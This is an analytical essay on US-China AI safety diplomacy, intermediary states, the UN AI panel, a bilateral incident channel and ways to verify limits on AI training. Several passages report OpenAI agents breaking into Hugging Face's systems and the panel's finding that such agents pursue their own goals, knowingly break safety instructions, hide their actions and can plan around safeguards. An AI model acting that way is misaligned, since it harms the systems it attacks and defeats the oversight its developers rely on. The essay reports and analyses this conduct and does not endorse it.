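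Washington has good reasons to hesitate. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American civilian reactors received, second only to Canada, according to *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026). China borders Kazakhstan and is one of its main trading partners. The political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, quoted in Haidar's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), thinks Kazakhstan is unlikely to stop working with China on AI. A poorer country with no uranium to sell would probably find it harder to refuse an ultimatum.

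Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Most other members of Pax Silica, including Greece and Panama, did not sign either, so Kazakhstan's absence does not necessarily mean it was being punished.

Tokayev wants to help write AI rules as well as buy chips. In September, six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Washington Model, a set of voluntary rules for developing AI safely. Within days Tokayev made a proposal based on it, which Kazakhstan planned to take to the G20 summit. On 6 November he and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on AI security for Central Asian leaders. It would be an important change if Tokayev persuaded other WAICO members to adopt rules that American companies already follow.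 So far, the proposal and the meeting have done more for Kazakhstan's standing than for safety cooperation between the United States and China.

### A UN panel that Washington voted against

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and their remit excludes military uses, much as IIASA's did. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to regulate AI. It cannot pass binding rules.

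The United States soon turned against the UN's role in AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to establish centralised control of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its AI panel, with the United States and Paraguay against. Americans still serve on the panel, alongside Chinese experts, because members don't represent their governments.

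The American objection may be more about where the panel's reports could lead than about the panel itself, since scientists who write reports can't control anything. Governments set up a panel to assess the evidence on climate change and later negotiated treaties that relied on its work. An administration that expects the same to happen with AI has a reason to oppose the AI panel.

The experts first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two chairs, said science could not rule out more capable AI causing catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report also covered jobs, health, human rights and culture. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so the UN panel has probably added more political standing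 than new science.

Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its second publication, an assessment of the incident, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long said that loss of control would require an AI with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

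The panel drew two lessons from the incident. One was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which companies know how to fix. The other was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. Better passwords and firewalls would not solve that, and safeguards might fail against agents that understand them well enough to plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

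The UN panel's assessment of OpenAI's accident is the most useful thing any of the three go-betweens has produced. Chinese officials could have dismissed a similar CAISI assessment of a Chinese company's accident as propaganda, and American officials could have dismissed a Chinese account of OpenAI's. An assessment by a panel with members from all regions is harder to dismiss. But the panel cannot make a company hand over its records, so it depends on what companies and governments choose to reveal. It would probably find out even less about an accident in a secret government laboratory.

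The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July, has produced less. It was open to every UN member and planned for two days. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described the central question as whether AI could benefit everyone safely and fairly, which is too broad to settle in that time. New chairs are planning a second round, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that they use the panel's findings to structure it. That could help, because governments asked to discuss how companies should report escaped agents would find it harder to fall back on general principles.

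Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that bodies like the panel, which depend on both scientists and governments, lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The American vote makes that balance harder to achieve. If the experts soften their findings to win Washington over, other scientists may stop trusting them, and if they criticise mainly American companies, Washington will feel that it was right.

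### Proposals for joint action by middle powers

Other proposals would have middle powers act together. These are countries other than the United States and China with significant economic or diplomatic influence, and the proposals differ on what they should use it for.

Turbov wants these go-betweens to keep hosting talks. He argues that whoever hosts a discussion helps to set its agenda. His example is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which works with Washington on technical standards and with Beijing on its governance initiative without adopting either side's position. Countries could also accept each other's rules when different rules achieve the same result. For instance, one government might require a human to approve important AI decisions, while another might require companies to tell the people affected. Both rules would make the decisions easier to challenge.

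This is a sensible way to handle transparency, but it is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. Suppose a Chinese and a British laboratory each certify that a model can't help someone make a pathogen. Brazil could treat their certificates as equivalent only if it knew that both laboratories had tried equally hard to get dangerous answers, so China and Britain would still need a common way of testing.

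At Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together or see larger ones decide for them. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. Such a group could easily become another AI bloc, though one less dependent on Washington.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers pool their resources to build advanced AI. They would start far behind. According to Epoch AI's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together account for only about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022, and American companies own some of that. A joint project might still give its members a model that nobody could suddenly take away from them, even if it was not among the best, but the project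 would also add another developer to the race.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the most ambitious plan, in which middle powers would agree not to build AI far more capable than humans and use trade restrictions to press the superpowers to do the same. Some middle powers control things the superpowers need, such as the Dutch machines for making advanced chips. But the Dutch could not even get an early exemption for Nexperia. The plan would need many governments to accept retaliation from Washington and Beijing at the same time, while most of them are still competing for chips and investment from both.

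### How pressure to choose sides limits go-betweens

Of the three current go-betweens, Singapore is the most exposed to pressure. It has signed both of Pax Silica's declarations, and American chips exported there now require licences. If its safety institute wanted to buy new chips so that American and Chinese researchers could test models together, US officials could delay the project by processing the licence application slowly. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an obvious partner, is also on the Entity List.

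IIASA had a milder version of this problem. In 1970 the Soviets hinted that they might join only if the institute was exempt from the American embargo on selling them computers. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets did not press it. In the 1980s the institute changed its international computer connections, partly to address American security concerns. Its researchers could study forests or population with modest computers, but testing a frontier model requires powerful chips.

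The pressure comes from Beijing as well as Washington. Haidar notes that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models, even as Xi promotes open ones. A go-between that lost access to either country's best models would have much less to offer the other country.

Rivalry also makes go-betweens more valuable, up to a point. Kazakhstan gets attention because both sides want it, and would get less if they were on good terms. It therefore has a reason to keep talking to both but only a weak reason to help them settle their differences. An ultimatum to choose a side would end even this limited role, because Kazakhstan would have little influence over WAICO's members if it left WAICO, and little to offer Beijing if it left Pax Silica.

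The UN is harder to pressure into choosing a side, since the United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council and the panel started work despite the American vote. But the UN can't get information that Washington and Beijing withhold. To compare an accident at OpenAI with one at Moonshot, the panel would need records from both companies, and the two governments would probably have to agree first that sharing them was safe.

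## The US-China AI talks of 2024 to 2026

An intermediary can't make Washington or Beijing share information, so direct talks between the two governments matter more than any other forum. By December 2026 these talks had produced a pledge about nuclear weapons, a vaguer one about other military decisions, and a plan for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The United States was restricting China's access to chips throughout. This is fairly good evidence against the critics' claim that blocs prevent joint work, but the joint work is still limited, and there is little sign that the restrictions led China to negotiate.

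### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI. American chip controls hadn't prevented the meeting, but the Chinese said they had used part of it to object to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations published no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was president.

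Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that commitment in 2022, so only Xi's agreement was new. The agreement was easy to make, since neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither country can check whether the other is complying. It also covers only the final decision. If an AI system misread satellite images and produced a false warning that missiles would land in ten minutes, a president would still decide whether to fire back, but would base that decision on the false warning.

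Two weeks later the United States announced another round of chip controls, and China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of several metals used in chipmaking. Neither government withdrew the nuclear pledge. This is only weak evidence that safety cooperation can survive a trade dispute, because a promise that requires no sacrifice is likely to survive one.

### How the talks resumed

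Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, though accounts of the outcome differ slightly. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported an agreement to hold a new round of talks, with few details. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. They probably agreed in principle and left the details for later.

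Both governments had become more worried since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyberattack abilities. Some Americans also wanted the talks as a way to learn about China's AI. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue let Washington see where China was going with AI and understand its weaknesses, "much less how to exploit it". This argument might persuade a sceptical senator to support the talks, but a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to tell delegates to share very little.

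The next meeting was on 20 September in New York, between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press).

China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Security officials and diplomats had run the Geneva meeting, but trade negotiators now handled the subject. They meet often and have their leaders' attention, unlike the Geneva delegations. However, AI safety is now on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths, so either side could trade it for something else. Bessent's department also lacks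 the experts who would recognise an escaped model, because they work at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

In public, Trump said almost the opposite. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

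Trump could reject global rules and still want a direct line to Beijing, because the line gives no international body any power over American companies. But his position limits what the talks can become, since a rule that bound both countries' companies would be the kind of guardrail he was rejecting.

### The White House and Chinese texts

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes from both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, while the Chinese State Council said it would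 take place in November.

"Superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" as a new name for it, so his term covers even spam filters. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text never uses it. Either Xi agreed out of politeness and his officials ignored it, or the agreement was looser than the White House suggested.

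The difference in names is mostly cosmetic, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. A duty officer who took "SI incident" in its usual sense might think the channel was only for machines more capable than humans, and not report an ordinary agent breaking into power companies. Listing the events that require a call would solve the problem, whichever name the two governments preferred.

In the same statement, China said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible (Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026)). That makes two separate lines, one for the militaries and one for AI incidents, though an AI agent that disabled a radar station would concern both.

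### What counts as an incident

Neither government had said in September which events would require a warning or what the warning should contain, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out. The best guide to what Chinese officials wanted is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to work on specifics in November. It listed three subjects:

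- how to grade AI risks, including what makes a loss of control severe
- which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country fails to report one
- how to bring other countries into the discussion

The second of these is more demanding than anything Washington has described in public. The two sides also seem to have different kinds of incident in mind. Bessent spoke of events that could affect national security, while the Chinese account gives the example of a model that escapes or runs out of control.

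In the July accident, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. This was plainly an incident by the Chinese test, but it might not have been by the American one, because the victim was a private company and nobody attacked a government or a power grid. If something similar happened next year, American officials could honestly decide that they didn't owe China a warning, and Chinese officials could just as honestly conclude that the United States had hidden an accident from them.

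Engineers at OpenAI or Moonshot would be the first to notice such an event, but neither government has said how companies would fit into the system. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok quote, called private-sector involvement a missing element. A warning would have to go from an engineer to the company's managers, then to a ministry, then abroad, and at each step someone would have a reason to wait for clearer facts. Two months after the summit, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

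The biggest practical doubt about the new channel, however well it is designed, is probably whether Chinese officials would answer in a crisis. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders seem to use silence to show displeasure, whereas Soviet leaders used the 1963 hotline when it was needed. Only a real emergency or a serious rehearsal would settle the doubt.

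Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the system would require the two governments only to admit that they share some weaknesses, not to trust each other first. He wants named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, so that each side can quickly establish what happened and whether the other intended it. His argument fits the Cold War cases, in which the superpowers exchanged warnings without much trust, but those exchanges worked because both sides had settled such details beforehand.

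### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration and three days after the United States announced its new chip curbs. The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, farm goods and Iran, so AI can't have received much time.

Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

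Bessent described a more specific result to CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, includes two versions of it. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched without a human.

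These are very different promises. A drone that finds and destroys a single truck by itself would break the first promise but not the second, because one truck isn't a major operation. The second promise would also allow a general to approve an offensive in the morning and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day. Either version of the pledge covers more than the Lima statement, but the nuclear decision in that statement was easier to identify. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The public account of the pledge also comes mainly from Bessent, who runs the Treasury, not the armed forces.

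It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for that month. Neither government seems to have announced a session since. Officials may have met quietly or missed the date, or the two governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as the session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives their officials another deadline.

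The law scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go much further than warnings, which come after something has gone wrong and require nothing of companies beforehand.

### Did the pressure help or hurt?

Defenders of a coalition can say that American pressure produced these talks. Others can say that the talks went ahead despite the pressure, which would count against the view that blocs prevent cooperation. The order of events helps to tell which explanation is right.

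| Meeting | Result | American restrictions around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views, no second meeting | Broad chip controls in force since 2022 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Pledge on human control of nuclear weapons | More chip controls two weeks later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks to resume, nothing signed | Some easing, with case-by-case reviews of H200 sales since January |
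| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Distillation accusations against six Chinese companies 12 days before the New York talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and a military pledge, both undefined | New chip rule three days earlier |

The argument that pressure makes China willing to negotiate rests mostly on Bessent's remark in May that China was interested because the United States was ahead. The timing does little to support it. China had already come to Geneva two years earlier, and the talks resumed after Washington had relaxed some of its restrictions. The United States, the stronger side, also proposed the incident channel in September, although negotiating from strength is supposed to make the weaker side offer something.

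The size of the American lead can't explain why talks stop and start, because it has stayed roughly constant. The lead was also there during the 28 months between Geneva and New York, when the two governments held no formal AI talks. A defender could still argue that the lead matters and small changes in the controls don't, and that may be so.

The chips gave Washington limited leverage. Loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, but he accepted the dialogue without getting it. In November, Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. Even so, China would be hard to win over with an offer of more chips while it was turning down those it could already buy.

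Shared alarm explains the timing somewhat better. Mythos came out a month before the Beijing summit, and the Hugging Face attack came two months before the incident channel. If alarm was the cause, the talks would resemble those of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But leaders who plan to meet four times in one year also need something to announce each time, which could explain the timing without any alarm.

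The talks seem to have survived the pressure, but the pressure doesn't seem to have caused them. The strongest example from these talks is in September, when the two sides agreed on a channel even though American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. But agreeing on a channel required little of either side. The Incidents at Sea meetings of the 1980s are better evidence that talks can survive pressure, because the American and Soviet navies raised violations with each other and changed what they did, whereas Washington and Beijing are not yet known to have exchanged any warnings about AI.

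Pressure may also have kept the talks small. The 中国经济网 commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) welcomed the dialogue and said that technology and trade barriers shrink the room for cooperation. Chinese state-run outlets would say this in any case, and nobody has named a joint safety project that the two governments planned and then dropped because of the chip controls. If the November session turns out to have failed because of the 16 November rule, critics would have their first specific example of lost cooperation.

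Bessent presents the talks and the race as separate matters. He said on CNBC that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit that account very well. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the attacking agents came from California. He said his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

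### What scientists had already agreed

Researchers had written down much of what the governments have left undefined before the official talks began. Since October 2023, leading researchers from China and Western countries have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial conferences. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University.

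In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. In Venice that September, two years before Washington and Beijing announced a channel for discussing AI, the scientists called for safety authorities in different countries to agree on incident reporting and emergency plans.

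These red lines could serve as a first draft of the missing thresholds, though they would not settle every case. The attack on Hugging Face was certainly autonomous, but whether it did "serious" harm depends on how one counts the cost of the clean-up. Officials would still need to agree on a damage figure or a list of protected systems, but that is a much smaller question than the one they face now.

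It is difficult to show that the scientists influenced the governments, because a hotline is an obvious idea that Bessent could have taken from the Cold War. But some of the scientists advise their governments or helped to found China's counterpart to a safety institute, so their ideas had a way to reach officials. Ideas can also reach officials through other unofficial talks, such as those the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. In October 2026, experts at Brookings were discussing practical steps for the new dialogue (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

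Scientists can speak more freely because their statements bind no one. This also means a red line that Yao and Bengio both sign does not oblige Alibaba or OpenAI to do anything.

### Which work rivals can share

Two studies from 2025 examined what such talks should cover. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. They read more than 40 American and Chinese documents in the original languages, including government policies and companies' own rules. They sorted the contents by risk and proposed remedy, using categories adapted from an existing archive of AI laws and policies, and compared the two countries in each category.

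They found moderate or strong overlap between the two countries' documents in several areas. Both sets raised concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how those systems reach decisions. Both also favoured consulting a wide range of groups and described AI as a tool that can improve safety.

This is useful for choosing an opening topic, but it measures what governments and companies write, which is often more agreeable than what they do. The overlap is also greatest on general principles. An American and a Chinese official can both want reliable AI and still disagree about whether a model that fails one test in fifty is reliable enough to release. A dialogue also sometimes needs something other than agreement. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both already wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but they lacked a quick way to send each other messages.

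The study by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, cited earlier for its example of weapon locks, begins with the risks of cooperation. Siddiqui worked on both, so they are not fully independent. The researchers considered verification methods, shared protocols, common infrastructure and tests of what models can do. For each area, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They judged verification and protocols the most suitable for cooperation. This ranking is based on the researchers' reasoning about each risk, not on an experiment.

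Sharing a protocol for testing dangerous models is less risky than sharing the test questions. If American officials gave China such a protocol, it might tell testers to disconnect the machine from the internet, keep complete logs and have two people approve every change. A Chinese laboratory that followed it would be safer but no better at building models. If the officials instead shared their test questions about pathogens, they would reveal which steps in making a weapon they consider hardest. If the two countries shared software, either side could hide a flaw in it and later use it to break in.

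By this standard, Washington and Beijing have chosen sensible subjects. An incident channel is a protocol, and so is most of the good testing practice that Bessent hoped to exchange. Neither requires the United States to loosen its chip controls, so a coalition that kept the controls could still do this work. But a protocol only helps if people follow it. The Chinese want consequences when a country fails to report an incident, but neither government has said how the other side would find out.

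## Checking an AI agreement, and what a coalition of chip suppliers adds

The United States and China could run an incident channel without much checking, but a limit on training powerful models would need more, because each would suspect the other of training one in secret. Defenders of a coalition think that states which jointly control the supply of chips could verify compliance. Their sales records would help, but a coalition that refuses to sell chips to China has fewer sales to record, and it can't inspect a Chinese data centre unless China agrees.

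### A draft treaty with China as a founder

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risk of AI causing human extinction, published a draft treaty that shows how much checking a strict limit on AI training would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Companies had already trained models above that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

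The treaty would give every member 120 days to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and put it in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty would ban research into more efficient training methods because the computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year.

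The United States and China would be the first two members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. The members would therefore form an AI bloc, but one that China had helped to found.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a violator's data centres or seize its chips, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

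The draft has a serious weakness in the case that matters most, when China or the United States is suspected of cheating. A surprise inspection of a site needs the consent of the whole council, so either country could block one on its own territory. The accuser would then have only its own intelligence and weapons, and a Chinese promise not to retaliate for an American air strike would be worth very little. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready to sign such a treaty. But any strict limit would raise the same problems of finding the chips and knowing what they are used for.

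### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 survey, separates methods that need little or no access to a suspected country from methods that need its permission. A coalition without China could count on only the first kind.

Satellites can look for data centres without the host country's permission. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s is easy to spot because it usually has its own electrical substation and gives off a lot of heat. Satellite images become unreliable at around 1,000 chips. A government could also hide a data centre inside another facility that uses a lot of power, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to better methods, because a state can build data centres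 underground or underwater.

Hiding chips underwater would be difficult, though. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a secret underwater site could support a training run on 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. An underground site would be much easier to maintain than an underwater one, and its construction would be easier to conceal, though the finished site might be easier to detect.

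A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample. This is fairly simple for new chips, but for the millions already in use, officials would have to reconstruct the history from sales records.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also considers remote video tours, which are fairly well established, and a newer idea, in which the seller tells a buyer to return particular chips at short notice. A buyer who had secretly passed those chips on would struggle to comply.

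### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector in a data center with 50,000 chips can count them but can't see whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to find out, but the most informative methods are the furthest from being ready to use.

Chips could keep a signed record of the code and data they used. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around the current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules. Fixing the flaws could mean replacing the chips, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues think chips secure enough for this purpose will be ready between 2027 and 2030.

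Separate devices could instead record some of the data passing between chips, or measure how much power the chips draw. Inspectors would then rerun random parts of the training a company had declared and check whether they got the same results. The devices could work with existing chips, but the most precise version would need one per chip, and several technical problems are unsolved.

A cruder method is for inspectors to insist on slow cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so the data centre could go on serving customers but would be nearly useless for training.

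People may be the best source of evidence of violations for now. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could also interview staff, and intelligence agencies could look for leaks. None of this needs new technology, but Baker and colleagues say its reliability is unclear, since a government could use a small, carefully vetted team and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for years in breach of a treaty.

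| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power monitoring | Available now | Misses small or well-hidden sites |
| Chip registry | Feasible for new chips | Existing and smuggled chips |
| Visits to data centres | Available now | Needs permission and many inspectors |
| Records kept by the chips | Two to five years from 2025 | A state may be able to tamper with them |
| Devices attached to the chips | Needs more research | May require millions of trusted devices |
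| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Depends on people talking |

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets, which would remove one of the main objections to inspection. But most of the tools that protect secrets best are unfinished, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely on visits, interviews and spying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) tested several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report. Such assumptions are appropriate because the two governments trust each other so little.

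### How many chips a cheat would need

Suppose China and the United States agreed on a looser limit than MIRI's, and one of them secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic rate. The run would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

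Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips, which would reduce the number of chips to about 12,000.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The 29,000 chips needed for the secret run would be about 1.5 percent of that total. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million, about 45 times the number the run would need, so inspectors who relied on totals alone could not notice that the run's chips were missing.

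They would have a better chance of noticing the building, because 29,000 H100s at 700 watts each would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

| Secret run (operations) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the chips | Could outsiders find the site? |
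|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 200 megawatts | Very probably |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 20 megawatts | Probably |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.2 megawatts | Difficult without an informant |

The stricter the limit, the easier it is to break in secret. MIRI's limit would leave the largest margin of safety, but a violator could exceed it with a few hundred chips. A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to police, since a violator in China would need around 15 percent of the national chip stock, but it would also allow far more dangerous models. Training for longer would make cheating easier too, because 2,900 chips could finish the 10²⁶ run in under three years. Splitting the work among many small sites would also help a violator, and developers are getting better at doing this.

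Progress in algorithms makes these problems worse over time. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 29,000 chips today will need about 290 in a little over four years. A ban on research might slow that progress, but it would be harder to verify than a ban on large data centres. An agreement that relied on counting chips would therefore mostly delay the capabilities it restricted.

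### What a supplier coalition can offer

Nearly all of the most important companies in the AI chip supply chain are in Pax Silica countries or Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. An outsider would find it very hard to copy this supply chain in secret.

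These companies and their distributors also have sales records, which inspectors could check a declaration against. Suppose the records showed that Chinese buyers had received 1.2 million chips, and China declared 1.1 million. Inspectors could ask to see the other 100,000 or proof that they had been destroyed. Under MIRI's draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

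*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that states could develop inspections to catch smugglers who evade export controls, and later use them to monitor an international agreement. A coalition could start these inspections in Malaysia or the Gulf, where governments already have to promise that American chips won't reach the wrong users. Its members would learn how often video tours miss something before they needed to use them in China.

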